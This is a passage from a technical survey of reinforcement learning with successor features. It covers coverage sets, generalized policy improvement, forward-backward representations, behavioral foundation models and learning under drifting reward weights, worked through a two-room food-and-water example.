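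A coverage set can also leave out a policy that a nonlinear reward would favour. Suppose C gave only 0.5 of food and 0.5 of water. Going Middle and taking C would be worth 0.45 on every task, less than the better of Left and Right, so the set would leave it out. But it would be the only useful policy for an animal that needs food and water in equal amounts.

### Building the set task by task

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) adapted optimistic linear support, a method from research on multiple objectives, to successor features. Their version, SFOLS, chooses which weights the agent should train on next. It starts with the extreme tasks, where a single feature has all the weight, then looks for corners, the points where the best value among the stored policies changes slope.

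In the two-room world, the agent first learns to go Left for (1, 0) and Right for (0, 1). The values of these two policies are t and 1 − t, and the lines cross at t = 0.5. The agent therefore trains on (0.5, 0.5), finds Middle followed by C, and stores ψ = (0.63, 0.63). The new line crosses the old ones at t = 0.37 and t = 0.63, so the agent trains on those two tasks as well. The best value on both is 0.63, which a stored policy already achieves. No corners remain to test, so the method stops after training on five tasks and storing three policies.

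When there are several corners to test, SFOLS starts with the one that could bring the largest improvement. For each corner, it computes an optimistic bound on the best value, which is the largest ψ · w consistent with the best values found so far.

| Task (food, water) | Best stored value before training | Optimistic bound | Best value found |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| (0.63, 0.37) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
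| (0.37, 0.63) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The bound for (0.5, 0.5) is 1 because training on the extreme tasks shows that no policy collects more than 1 of food or 1 of water, but doesn't rule out a policy that collects 1 of each. Training on (0.5, 0.5) then shows that food and water together cannot exceed 1.26, which lowers the bound at the next corners to 0.73.

Testing the corners is enough because the true best value is convex in the weights. Between two neighbouring corners, the best stored value is a straight line. A convex function minus a straight line is still convex, so the gap between the true best value and the best stored value is largest at one end of the interval. If no policy improves on the stored ones at either end, none does in between. Alegre and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem by Cheng that states this for any number of features.

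The method also eventually stops. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023), which presents a related method, explains that a finite number of states and actions allows only finitely many deterministic policies, and hence finitely many corners. The number of tasks that SFOLS trains on grows at most in proportion to the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of corners.

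Once the set is complete, GPI is optimal for every allowed weighting, because the set contains an optimal policy for each one and GPI does at least as well as every stored policy. At that point the agent could also just follow the best stored policy, so GPI matters more while the set is incomplete. The agent can stop early, once no corner could bring an improvement larger than some tolerance, and its loss on any task will then be no larger than that tolerance. These guarantees assume that the agent solves each training task exactly. If its policies are only within ε of optimal, the finished set is also within ε of optimal.

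### Results with incomplete sets

Alegre and colleagues first tested the method on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which an agent controlling a submarine must balance the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The coverage set has ten policies, one for each treasure. With GPI, the agent could reproduce all ten after training on three tasks, compared with 13 tasks without it. GPI helps less in the two-room world, where it finds nothing new from Start until the agent has trained on a third task.

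Experiments compared SFOLS with choosing tasks at random and with worst-case policy iteration, a method by Zahavy and colleagues that always trains on the weights where the stored policies earn the least reward. In a version of the four-room environment, the worst-case method did better for the first five policies but then stopped improving, while SFOLS kept improving. In the arm-reaching environment, SFOLS solved the problem after five policies, and the other methods still had not solved it after about 15.

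The worst-case method stops early because it aims only to improve the worst case. In the two-room world, an agent that has learned only Middle and C earns 0.63 on every task. No library can earn more when food and water count equally, so the worst case cannot improve. The method can therefore stop before it has learned both Left and Right, even though each earns 1 on its own task.

In another test, the arm-reaching task changed without warning every 10,000 steps. With no further training, the SFOLS policies always earned at least as much reward as those from the other methods. The tests only used tasks from the range of non-negative weights that SFOLS was built to cover, so they do not show how well it performs when features become harmful.

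### One policy per feature

In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) wanted a small behaviour basis, a set of stored policies for GPI to combine. They proved that one policy per feature is enough under certain conditions. The agent learns each policy with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on all the others. For example, the policy for red objects collects red ones and avoids green ones.

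The conditions are strict. The dynamics must be deterministic, each feature must be either zero or one fixed positive amount, and the agent must be able to obtain any feature without triggering the others. The proof also assumes no discounting, so GPI is guaranteed to collect the highest possible total reward but may take longer than necessary.

The negative weights matter because a policy trained with a weight of zero on green objects doesn't learn to avoid them. Alver and Precup tested this in a 10 × 10 grid with two types of object. Policies trained on the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the usual choice in earlier work, did badly when the agent had to collect one type and avoid the other. Two policies each trained with one positive and one negative weight did well on all 17 test tasks, and adding as many as three more policies made no difference.

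They considered a guarantee of full optimality impractical because they thought it would require policies for infinitely many weightings. A coverage set doesn't need infinitely many policies, since many weightings share the same optimal policy. Their basis, however, covers negative weights and doesn't require a search for corner weightings.

The two-room world does not meet their conditions, because the amounts vary and Left gives food on the first step. Their procedure would produce the food and water policies again, and GPI would still earn only 0.5 when food and water count equally. Alegre and colleagues tested the method in their four-room experiment, where it performed poorly, and they attributed this to discounting.

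### What happens with more features

With two features, corners are easy to find because they lie on a line. With three, they are points where three planes meet, and their number can rise quickly as more features are added. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) uses the general bound that a flat-sided shape with n sides in d dimensions has at most on the order of n^⌊d/2⌋ corners, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. Each stored policy adds one side to the surface of best values, so the number of corners can grow like n² with four features and n⁴ with eight.

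The number of policies needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a corridor has ten rooms, and each room offers a choice between two goods found in no other room. With one feature per good, there are 20 features and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to walk through the corridor. Each way is the best for some weights, so a coverage set needs 1,024 policies.

GPI needs only one of these policies because no choice in this corridor affects what the agent can collect later, so the stored ψ always ranks the two goods in a room correctly. GPI needs more stored policies when the value of an early choice depends on later ones, as it does with Middle.

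Dayan's successor representation is an extreme case, because it has one feature for every state. A coverage set would contain an optimal policy for every reward that depends only on the state. Alegre and colleagues point out that SFOLS could build this set in principle, but the number of corners would make this difficult in practice.

In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) compute the set of every ψ that a policy could achieve from each state, instead of storing a list of policies. At Start, this set is a pentagon whose corners are the five possible results: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.81, 0), (0, 0.81) and (0.63, 0.63). For any weights, the agent can find the best value by checking the corners, so it does not miss Middle and C. But the exact sets can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Brantley and colleagues assumed an accurate model of the environment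 and tested approximate versions on small problems.

Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, kept the library of policies but changed how the agent combines them. In the option keyboard, a method from 2019, a second policy chooses new weights in every state, and GPI uses those instead of the task's own. The 2025 method builds a basis for the option keyboard that is never larger than the coverage set and still gives optimal behavior for every allowed weighting.

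In the two-room world, the food policy alone is enough. At Start, the second policy can choose the weights (−0.6, −0.8). Left is then worth −0.6, Right −0.8 and Middle about −0.49, so the agent goes Middle. In the second room, the second policy switches to equal positive weights, and the agent takes C.

This saving requires extra learning, because the agent has to learn which weights to use in each state. To account for this, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues gave their method and SFOLS the same amount of experience, and used half of their method's share to train the second policy. In a robot-arm task, their method's lead over SFOLS grew as they raised the number of features from two to eight. They used one network to predict ψ for all the stored policies, so a larger basis did not require more networks.

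The option keyboard also makes the agent's weights harder to interpret. At Start, both weights are negative even though the task rewards both food and water. Someone who read these weights as the agent's goal would conclude that it was trying to avoid food and water, when it was about to collect them.

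## One network trained for all rewards

An agent that stores every policy separately can need a very large library, such as the 1,024 policies for the corridor with 20 features. A single neural network can replace the library if it takes the reward weights as an input and computes the successor features of the best policy for those weights. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) proposed such a network in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*. They combined successor features and GPI with universal value function approximators, which take a description of the task as an extra input and rely on the network to interpolate between tasks.

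### Universal successor features

The network computes ψ(s, a, z), where the task vector z has one number for each reward feature. These are the successor features of a policy π_z, which the network itself defines:

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z

To pursue the reward φ · w, the agent sets z = w. Then ψ(s, a, w) · w is the value, under this reward, of taking action a and following π_w afterwards. Since π_w takes the action with the highest value in every state, its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so no other policy can do better. This holds if the network computes ψ exactly.

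In the two-room world, going Middle from Start has three possible predictions, depending on the weight z puts on food. The weight on water is 1 minus the weight on food.

| Weight on food | Choice of π_z in the second room | ψ for Middle at Start |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.22 | B | (0, 0.81) |
| 0.22 to 0.78 | C | (0.63, 0.63) |
| above 0.78 | A | (0.81, 0) |

With z = (0.5, 0.5), Middle is worth 0.63 and the agent goes there, which it did not do when it used GPI over the food and water policies. But the correct prediction jumps from one row to the next, while a neural network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so the network is likely to make errors near 0.22 and 0.78.

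The agent can also represent the policy and the task separately. Nikulski and colleagues write the value as ψ(s, a, z) · w, where z selects the policy and w holds the weights of the current reward. The agent can then evaluate several values of z under the same w and apply GPI to the results, in case the policy for z = w is poor.

Someone still has to supply the features φ, and the method covers only rewards that are weighted sums of them. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the "curse of φ" and adds that if a separate procedure learns φ first, nothing guarantees that a network can accurately predict their future sums.

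### The forward-backward factorization

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) avoids choosing features separately by starting from the successor measure M, which extends Dayan's table of visits to continuous spaces. M counts visits to regions, because an agent in a continuous space will almost never visit exactly the same point twice. In this version, the count begins with the next state, and the reward r(s′) depends on the state the agent reaches.

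The forward-backward method approximates M with two neural networks, F and B, which both produce vectors of d numbers:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

M belongs to the policy π_z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. The forward vector F summarizes what follows from an action under π_z, and the backward vector B summarizes how the agent can reach a state. If their product is large, the agent is likely to reach s′ from s.

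The task vector for a reward is the average of the backward vectors, each multiplied by the reward of its state:

z = E[ r(s′) · B(s′) ]

The average runs over the states in the training data. The action-value then follows in two lines:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′) = Σ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′) · r(s′)

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · E[ r(s′) · B(s′) ] = F(s, a, z) · z

In each state, π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. It therefore maximizes its own action-values, and it is optimal for r by the same argument as before.

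The two-room world has a simple exact factorization. Suppose each of the six actions leads to its own state, and each of these states makes up one sixth of the data. B(s′) can then be a list of six numbers with a 1 in the position of s′ and zeros elsewhere. F is the list of expected visits multiplied by six, and z is the list of rewards divided by six. If food and water each count for half, the entry of z for C is 0.7 / 6. An agent that goes Middle and then takes C makes one visit to the second room, which has no reward, and 0.9 discounted visits to the state after C. The entry of F for C is therefore 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, and F · z = 5.4 × 0.7 / 6 = 0.63.

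This factorization also works for the animal that can use food only with an equal amount of water. Its task vector is zero everywhere except at C, so Middle is worth 0.63 and Left and Right are worth nothing. A weighted sum of food and water alone could not express that reward.

But the list has one entry for every state the agent can reach, as Dayan's table does. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact factorization needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. In a continuous environment that number is infinite. A model with 50 dimensions is therefore an approximation, and its policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the 50 components of B. Universal successor features with 50 features have the same guarantee for weighted sums of those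 features.

Zheng and colleagues also showed that with too few dimensions, the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Wrong values don't always change which action ranks highest, so they conclude only that the resulting policy may not be optimal. Some families of tasks need few dimensions. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) gives the example of a ring of positions on which the agent can step left or right. Two features, the sine and cosine of the position's angle, are enough for an optimal policy to reach any position, however many positions the ring has.

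### Training on steps without rewards

The training data are recorded steps, each with a state s, an action a and the state s⁺ that came next. They contain no rewards. For each step, the training procedure draws a task vector z and another state s′ from the data, and it adjusts F and B to reduce the loss

L = E[ ( F(s, a, z) · B(s′) − γ · F̄(s⁺, π_z(s⁺), z) · B̄(s′) )² ] − 2 · E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ]

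The bars mark copies of the networks that change more slowly, a common way to stabilize such updates.

The loss comes from the Bellman equation for visits, which Dayan's table also obeys. The squared term brings the prediction closer to the discounted prediction from one step later. With that term alone, the networks could reduce the loss to zero by always predicting zero visits. The last term prevents this by raising F · B for the state that came next.

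This form is useful because it contains no unknown probabilities. The squared error in the full Bellman equation includes the probability of moving to s′ divided by ρ(s′), and the data don't give either number directly. But averaging over states drawn from ρ cancels the division by ρ(s′), which leaves an average over the next states in the data.

Doubling F and halving B leaves their product the same, so Touati and colleagues add a term that keeps the components of B uncorrelated and at a fixed scale. A robot with continuous movements cannot compare all possible actions, so a third network learns to output actions with a high F · z.

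When the components of B are uncorrelated and have the right scale, F(s, a, z) contains the successor features of B, so the forward-backward method learns both the features and the predictions about them from the same loss.

### Turning a new reward into a task vector

After training, F, B and the policy network stay fixed. Given a new reward, the agent samples states, multiplies each state's backward vector by its reward and averages the results. It then passes this average to the policy network as z and acts. To reach a particular state g, it can set z = B(g). Touati and colleagues define zero-shot reinforcement learning as solving new tasks in this way, without further learning or planning. They call the method "few-shot" when the agent has to estimate z from examples of the reward.

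An agent with universal successor features finds z by least-squares regression, the same way the 2017 agent found its weights. If the features cannot express the reward exactly, z depends on how often each state appears in the sample.

This can matter a lot for the animal that needs food and water in equal amounts. Suppose φ contains only food and water. If each of the six steps appears equally often, least squares gives both a weight of about 0.18, and the agent goes Middle and takes C, which is the best plan for this animal. If Left appears ten times as often as each of the other steps, the weights become 0.03 for food and 0.21 for water, and the agent goes Right, which gets the animal nothing.

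With the balanced sample, the two weights are equal, so they point in the same direction as the task vector of an animal for which food and water each count for half. The network behaves identically for both animals although their rewards differ, and z alone is not enough to identify which reward it came from.

The forward-backward average also has a weakness, because it assumes that states appear in the reward sample as often as in the training data. In the exact example above, with food and water each counting for half, suppose Left appears in the reward sample twice as often as any other step. The estimated value of Left rises to 0.86 and the value of Middle falls to 0.54, so the agent goes Left, even though the six numbers per state can express the reward perfectly.

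### A comparison on 13 tasks

Until 2022, researchers had tested the forward-backward method only on reaching goals in a few environments. Touati and colleagues then compared it with universal successor features built on ten different kinds of φ. They used 13 tasks from four simulated environments: reaching 20 goals in a maze, and four movements each for a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. Each model learned from movements recorded without the task rewards. For most tasks it then received 10,000 states with their rewards, but in the maze it was given the goal directly. Models had 50 dimensions, or 100 in the maze.

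The reference was TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained separately for each task on the same recordings with the rewards added. On average, the forward-backward models reached 81% of its score, and the best of the ten feature choices, Laplacian eigenfunctions, reached 74%. These eigenfunctions change slowly along the recorded paths but differ from one another.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The scores below come from the recordings made with random network distillation, an exploration method.

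| Task | Random features | Autoencoder | Laplacian | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, reach goals | 9 | 4 | 707 | 710 |
| Walker, walk | 152 | 457 | 748 | 760 |
| Cheetah, walk | 289 | 337 | 330 | 827 |
| Four-legged robot, jump | 770 | 474 | 490 | 651 |

An autoencoder learns features from which it can reconstruct the state. It fails in the maze because two coordinates already describe the agent's position, so other features would add little to the reconstruction. A weighted sum of the two coordinates always grows towards an edge or corner, so it cannot express a reward for reaching a goal in the middle of a room.

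The random features from an untrained network beat the forward-backward method at jumping. Touati and colleagues also point out that TD3 did very badly with the four-legged robot on one set of recordings, so other methods could reach a high percentage there with a low score. All the environments were deterministic, and the researchers described the experiments as small in scale.

### Meta's humanoid model

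Researchers now often call such systems behavioral foundation models, by analogy with language models that learn from broad data and then respond to prompts. Here the prompt is a reward, a goal or a movement to imitate. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained one called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body. Each state consists of 358 numbers and each action of 69.

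The forward-backward method alone doesn't determine which of the many possible movements a model should learn well. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that with limited dimensions and poor data, such models tend to collapse to a few policies. They therefore added 8,902 motion-capture recordings of people walking, dancing and doing other things, about 29 hours in total. The average backward vector over the frames of a recording gives it a task vector. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded states from the states that the model's policy visits for the same task vector. The policy then learns to maximize

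F(s, a, z) · z + α · Q_D(s, a, z)

where Q_D is higher for actions that lead to movements the discriminator takes for recorded ones, and α sets how much this counts. The model practised in simulation for 30 million steps.

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared the single network with algorithms trained separately for each reward, pose or motion. The tests covered 45 reward tasks, 50 hand-picked target poses and 990 motions that were not in the network's training data.

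| Test | Model with 25 million parameters | Model with 288 million parameters | Separately trained algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Test motions followed | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Across all the tests, the smaller model achieved 73.4% of the performance of the best separately trained algorithms. On the reward tests alone, it achieved 61%, and the larger model achieved 72%. Planning with a perfect simulator earned a reward of 178.5, higher than the smaller model's, but took at least 30 minutes for an episode that the model completed in 12 seconds. The model struggled with movements far from the recordings, such as moving on the ground. It also could not avoid obstacles or handle objects, because it received no information about its surroundings.

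Fifty people also watched videos of the smaller Meta Motivo model and TD3 on the same tasks. They judged the two about equally successful at the reward tasks, although TD3 had earned more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4%.

The additional term in the policy's objective, Q_D, helps to explain both results. Whatever reward the user supplies, it also pushes the policy toward movements like those in the recordings. The proof that π_z is optimal no longer applies, because it requires the policy to maximize F · z alone. The designers added this term on purpose, but it does not appear in the task vector.

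### The rewards built into training

No task's reward appears in these models' training data, but training still needs task vectors z, and each one defines a reward. For universal successor features, this reward is φ · z. For the forward-backward method, it is B · z if the components of B are uncorrelated and scaled as above. Choosing how to draw z therefore also means choosing a distribution over rewards. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) includes this distribution in the training loss and uses the same one for both methods.

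Touati and colleagues drew half of their task vectors uniformly from a sphere. The other half were vectors for reaching a state picked at random from the data. Tirinzoni and colleagues drew theirs from the recorded motions, states that the agent had visited, and the whole sphere. They say that any distribution covering the sphere is enough in theory, but they chose theirs to devote more of the network's capacity to tasks they considered meaningful.

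A uniform distribution also favours some tasks over others. If the task vectors in the two-room world point in every direction equally often, the best plans from Start occur with the following frequencies.

| Best plan | Share of task vectors |
|---|---|
| Left | 33% |
| Right | 33% |
| Middle, then A or B | 25% |
| Middle, then C | 8% |

Three quarters of these task vectors give food, water or both a negative weight. A designer who cares only about animals that need food and water would spend most of the training on tasks that never come up. With ten such features, only one vector in 1,024 would have no negative weights.

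In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue that uniform sampling also weakens the learning signal as the number of dimensions grows. They average a policy's successor features over its starting states and first actions. The dot product of this average and the task vector z is the policy's expected return on the task. The agent can learn which policies are better only if these returns differ. For task vectors of length 1 drawn uniformly, they prove that the variance of the returns across policies is, on average, the total variance of these averaged features divided by d, the number of dimensions. If the total variance is 1, the average variance of the returns is 0.02 with 50 dimensions and 0.001 with 1,000.

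The absolute numbers depend on the length of z. Touati and colleagues used vectors of length √d, which cancels the division by d. But if policies differ in only a few directions, a random task vector still distinguishes between them less well than a vector of the same length that points in one of those directions, because the random vector mostly points elsewhere.

Bendib and colleagues took their task vectors from the data instead. They cut the recorded paths into pieces of random length, added up the discounted features along each piece, and scaled the result to length 1. They then fitted a probability distribution to these vectors and drew z from it during training. With 50 dimensions, this did better than uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons on the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot, and about equally well in the other two. The average improvement was 20%.

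The difference was larger in high dimensions. With uniform sampling, scores often fell rapidly above 100 dimensions, and on the walker and cheetah they came close to complete failure at 750 and 1,000. Sampling from the data kept scores fairly stable. The drop under uniform sampling is a serious problem because the method's guarantee covers more rewards as d grows, but adding dimensions can make the trained policy worse.

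The 20% gain is relative to purely uniform sampling, so the improvement over the half-and-half mixture of Touati and colleagues may be smaller. The new distribution also gives more weight to behaviour that is common in the recordings, and Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that it may neglect behaviour that is possible but rare. Their test tasks, such as walking and jumping, are behaviours one would expect such data to contain.

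### Separating the representation from the policy

Other researchers have questioned whether features and policies need to be learned together. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learn φ by predicting the features of the next few states from the current features and the agent's actions. Because this prediction doesn't depend on any policy, it avoids errors that arise when a policy chooses actions missing from the recordings.

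On its own, this objective made the features of different states increasingly alike during training, which reduced the range of rewards they could express. Jajoo and colleagues prevented this by adding a term that keeps the features uncorrelated, and a weight as small as 0.01 was enough. They report that the method matches or surpasses more complex ones and still works on recordings with poor coverage, where earlier methods do badly. The policy that uses the features still has to train on task vectors, so this change doesn't remove the built-in distribution over rewards.

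Zheng and colleagues studied the same dependence in the forward-backward method. F predicts the visits of π_z, but π_z chooses its actions by F, so every update to F also changes what F has to predict. The usual proof that repeated Bellman updates converge therefore doesn't apply. In a test environment with only three states, the networks still had clear errors after 100,000 updates. The researchers leave open whether the method converges in general.

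Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data, so F needs no task vector and has a fixed target. In the three-state test, the errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 updates. A separate policy learns to choose actions with a high F · z, which amounts to one step of policy improvement for every reward.

One step of policy improvement is not always enough. Suppose the data come from an agent that chooses at random in the second room of the two-room world. Going Middle then yields, on average, 0.48 food and 0.48 water after discounting. If each counts for half, Middle is worth 0.48, less than the 0.5 for Left or Right, so the new policy never reaches C. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may be suboptimal when a task needs several steps of improvement.

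Their method still did better than the full one in eight of ten test domains. The reported average improvement is 24% in the paper's abstract and a factor of 1.4 in its results. Most of the absolute gain came from the four-legged robot, where the score rose from 246 to 645. On the walker, the score fell from 400 to 379.

These gains depend heavily on the baseline. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented all the methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. Their forward-backward models averaged 400 on the walker, 271 on the cheetah and 246 on the four-legged robot. Touati and colleagues' forward-backward models had averaged about 654, 513 and 606 with recordings from random network distillation. Differences in data and settings may explain some of this gap, but the one-step method scored higher than these earlier results only on the four-legged robot.

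## Learning while the reward weights drift

The four-room agent received a signal at every change of task, and a network trained for all rewards takes each new task vector as an input. Often an agent gets neither. An animal becomes a little less thirsty with every sip, so its reward weight on water falls while it is still learning its way around. An agent like this has to detect the change from the rewards it receives, possibly before it has finished learning ψ.

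### Slow predictions, fast weights

McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, studied agents that learn several predictions at once, each for its own fixed policy. Each prediction estimates the discounted future sum of a cumulant, a signal that takes the place of the reward. In one of their examples, the cumulant is the amount of food at a place where it slowly runs out.

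Their algorithm, SF-NR (successor features for non-stationary rewards), makes two updates at every step. For a table of ψ, they are

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α · ( φ + γ · ψ(s′, π(s′)) − ψ(s, a) )

w ← w + β · ( c − φ · w ) · φ

where c is the cumulant just observed and α and β are step sizes. The first update does not contain c. As long as the policy and the dynamics stay the same, its target stays the same too, and the agent can learn ψ slowly and accurately. The second update is the regression that the 2017 agent used. With a constant β, recent observations count most and old ones fade, so w can follow a moving target.

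Murphy's corridor shows how much this can help. Suppose the reward for leaving at the bottom rises by 0.01 every episode and all step sizes are 0.1. The reward estimate then settles 0.09 below the true reward. With an exact ψ, the value of S1 is 0.81 times this estimate, so it is too low by 0.07. An agent that learns values directly, one step at a time, has the same error of 0.09 in S3. But it updates S2 from the outdated value of S3, and S1 from the outdated value of S2, so the error grows to 0.17 in S2 and 0.23 in S1.

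Eligibility traces, which pass each new reward back along the recent path, reduce this delay. The direct learner in McLeod and colleagues' main comparisons used them, so it was a stronger baseline than the one in this example.

### From reward errors to value errors

McLeod and colleagues support the separation with two results. Both assume that the policy is fixed, that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, and that the agent already has an accurate ψ. The first result bounds the error in the values by the error in the estimated reward:

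‖v − v̂‖ ≤ ‖r − r̂‖ / (1 − γ)

Here v and r are the true values and rewards, v̂ and r̂ are the estimates, and the double bars stand for the root mean squared error over states. As in the bounds for GPI, the factor 1 / (1 − γ) accounts for an error at every future step. The bound holds if moving one step ahead never increases the average error. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 causes a value error of at most 0.1.

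The paper states this for any distribution that covers all states, but the argument requires the distribution of states the policy visits in the long run. Suppose state X always leads to Y, Y always leads back to itself, and X has 99% of the weight in the average. If the estimated reward is wrong by 0.1 in Y alone, the average reward error is 0.01, but the value error is about 0.9, nine times the formula's bound.

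The second result uses data reweighted to match the policy, which avoids this problem. The reward changes once, and the agent then observes T steps and fits the new weights by least squares. The bound on the squared value error falls roughly as log(T) / T. For learning values directly, McLeod and colleagues cite a bound that falls only as the fourth root of 1 / T when the updates are noisy. Going from 100 to 10,000 steps reduces log(T) / T about fiftyfold and the fourth root of 1 / T about threefold.

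This comparison doesn't count the work of learning ψ or cover weights that never stop moving. The separation speeds up convergence but doesn't necessarily improve the final answer. McLeod and colleagues show that both approaches converge to the same values when the estimates are linear, the traces are full-length and the rewards fit the features.

### Four goals in a T-shaped maze

The main experiments tested continual drift. In a T-shaped maze with four goals, the agent had to predict the discounted cumulant, with a discount of 0.9, for four policies that each take the shortest route to a different goal. Two goals had constant cumulants, drawn between −10 and 10 at the start of each run. A third, the distractor, gave pure noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The fourth, the drifter, started at 1 and moved at random by about 0.1 per step.

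First, the agent followed a fixed behaviour that visited all four goals. Over 30 runs, SF-NR made more accurate predictions than the direct learner, especially late in training, when what remained was mostly to track the drifting reward. A least-squares method that weighted old and new observations equally did much worse.

The agent then had to choose where to go. Its reward at each step was the total change in the parameters of its predictions, minus a small cost. This reward drifts even when the environment stays the same, because the changes shrink as the predictions improve. Once the agent has learned the constants and the average of the noise, it can learn more only from the drifter. With SF-NR, the agent came to visit mainly the drifter, but with direct value learning it kept returning to the distractor, whose noise continued to change the parameters.

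Replay, in which an agent stores old steps and trains on them again, made the direct learner worse because the stored cumulants were out of date. It improved SF-NR because that method used the stored steps only to train ψ.

In a continuous version of the maze, the choice of features also mattered a great deal. McLeod and colleagues used four features for the predictions, one per goal. They warn that if states along a route share features with the goal, regression leaves small errors in the predicted cumulant there, and ψ adds them up. The same applies to the features the agent uses to estimate its own reward. When the researchers replaced these with a general-purpose set about three times as large, the agent could not learn where to go.

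### What old weights leave behind

SF-NR can keep ψ steady because its policies never change. An agent that tries to maximize reward under drifting weights has to change its policy, and ψ then has to adapt as well, as Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016).

Suppose two agents in the two-room world each learn a single ψ for their own best policy, one with the weights (0.7, 0.3) and the other with (1, 0). Both go Left from Start, because Left is worth 0.7 to the first agent and Middle 0.63, while Left is worth 1 to the second and Middle 0.81. The weights then change to (0.5, 0.5).

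| Training weights | Choice learned in the second room | Stored ψ for Middle | Value of Middle at (0.5, 0.5) | New choice at Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | C | (0.63, 0.63) | 0.63 | Middle |
| (1, 0) | A | (0.81, 0) | 0.405 | Left |

The agent trained at (0.7, 0.3) switches as soon as it has the new weights, while the one trained at (1, 0) stays with Left, worth 0.5. They share the same environment and the same estimate of w, and they behaved identically from Start before the change. Only their entries for Middle differ, because they learned different choices from their past rewards in a room that neither normally entered. Researchers often describe ψ as the part of the value that doesn't depend on the reward, which is true only for a given policy, and past rewards determined which policy these agents learned.

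If nobody announces the change, the agents first have to detect it. Going Left reveals only the weight on food. The agent trained at (0.7, 0.3) switches to Middle once its estimate of that weight falls below 0.51, even if its estimate for water is still 0.3. The other agent still estimates the weight on water as zero. Even after it learns the correct weights, it needs to visit the second room to correct its entry for Middle. With a step size of 0.1, six visits are enough. If it moves at random 10% of the time and otherwise goes Left, it enters that room about once in 30 episodes, so the correction takes about 180 episodes.

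The same process can erase a useful prediction. Suppose the agent that has learned (0.63, 0.63) for Middle spends a long time with the weights (1, 0). Its best choice in the second room becomes A, and each exploratory visit moves the entry for Middle towards (0.81, 0). After nine visits, Middle would be worth less than 0.5 under the weights (0.5, 0.5), so the agent goes Left when those weights return, although it once had the right prediction. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new overwrites something old.

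A library of policies avoids this by keeping the old ψ. In their work on robot navigation, Zhang and colleagues preserved old solutions even when the features themselves changed. On each new task, their agent starts from a copy of its networks and learns linear maps from the new features back to the old ones. It also re-estimates ψ for the old policies using the new features. But this method requires clear boundaries between tasks. If the weights drift a little at every step, there is no obvious moment to save a copy.

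### Features that collapse

In the two-room world, φ is simply food and water. An agent that sees only images has to learn its features, and learning them together with ψ can go badly wrong. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, analysed the usual loss for ψ:

L = ½ · ‖ φ(s′) + γ · ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ‖²

If the network can also change φ, it can reduce this loss to zero by giving every state the same features. For example, if γ = 0.9, φ is the same vector of length 1 everywhere, and ψ is 10 times that vector, then the three terms add up to 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 times the vector. The predictions are perfect, but they are identical for all states and actions, so the agent can't use them to choose what to do. Chua and colleagues call this representation collapse. When they trained an agent with this loss in a small grid world, its successor features for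 different states came to point in almost the same direction.

Earlier methods prevented collapse with additional losses. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from φ. Chua and colleagues dropped the usual loss for ψ and used two others:

L_w = ½ · ( r − φ(s′) · w )²

L_ψ = ½ · ( r + γ · max ψ(s′, a′) · w − ψ(s, a) · w )²

The maximum is over the next action a′. L_w changes only w, because a stop-gradient prevents it from changing φ. L_ψ is the ordinary Q-learning loss with ψ · w as the action-value, and it trains both ψ and the image encoder that produces φ. Constant features no longer minimise the losses, because the rewards differ between states. The stop-gradient is important when rewards are rare, because without it the network can predict the many zero rewards by shrinking φ towards zero. In a 3D maze, the agent learned much less well without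 the stop-gradient.

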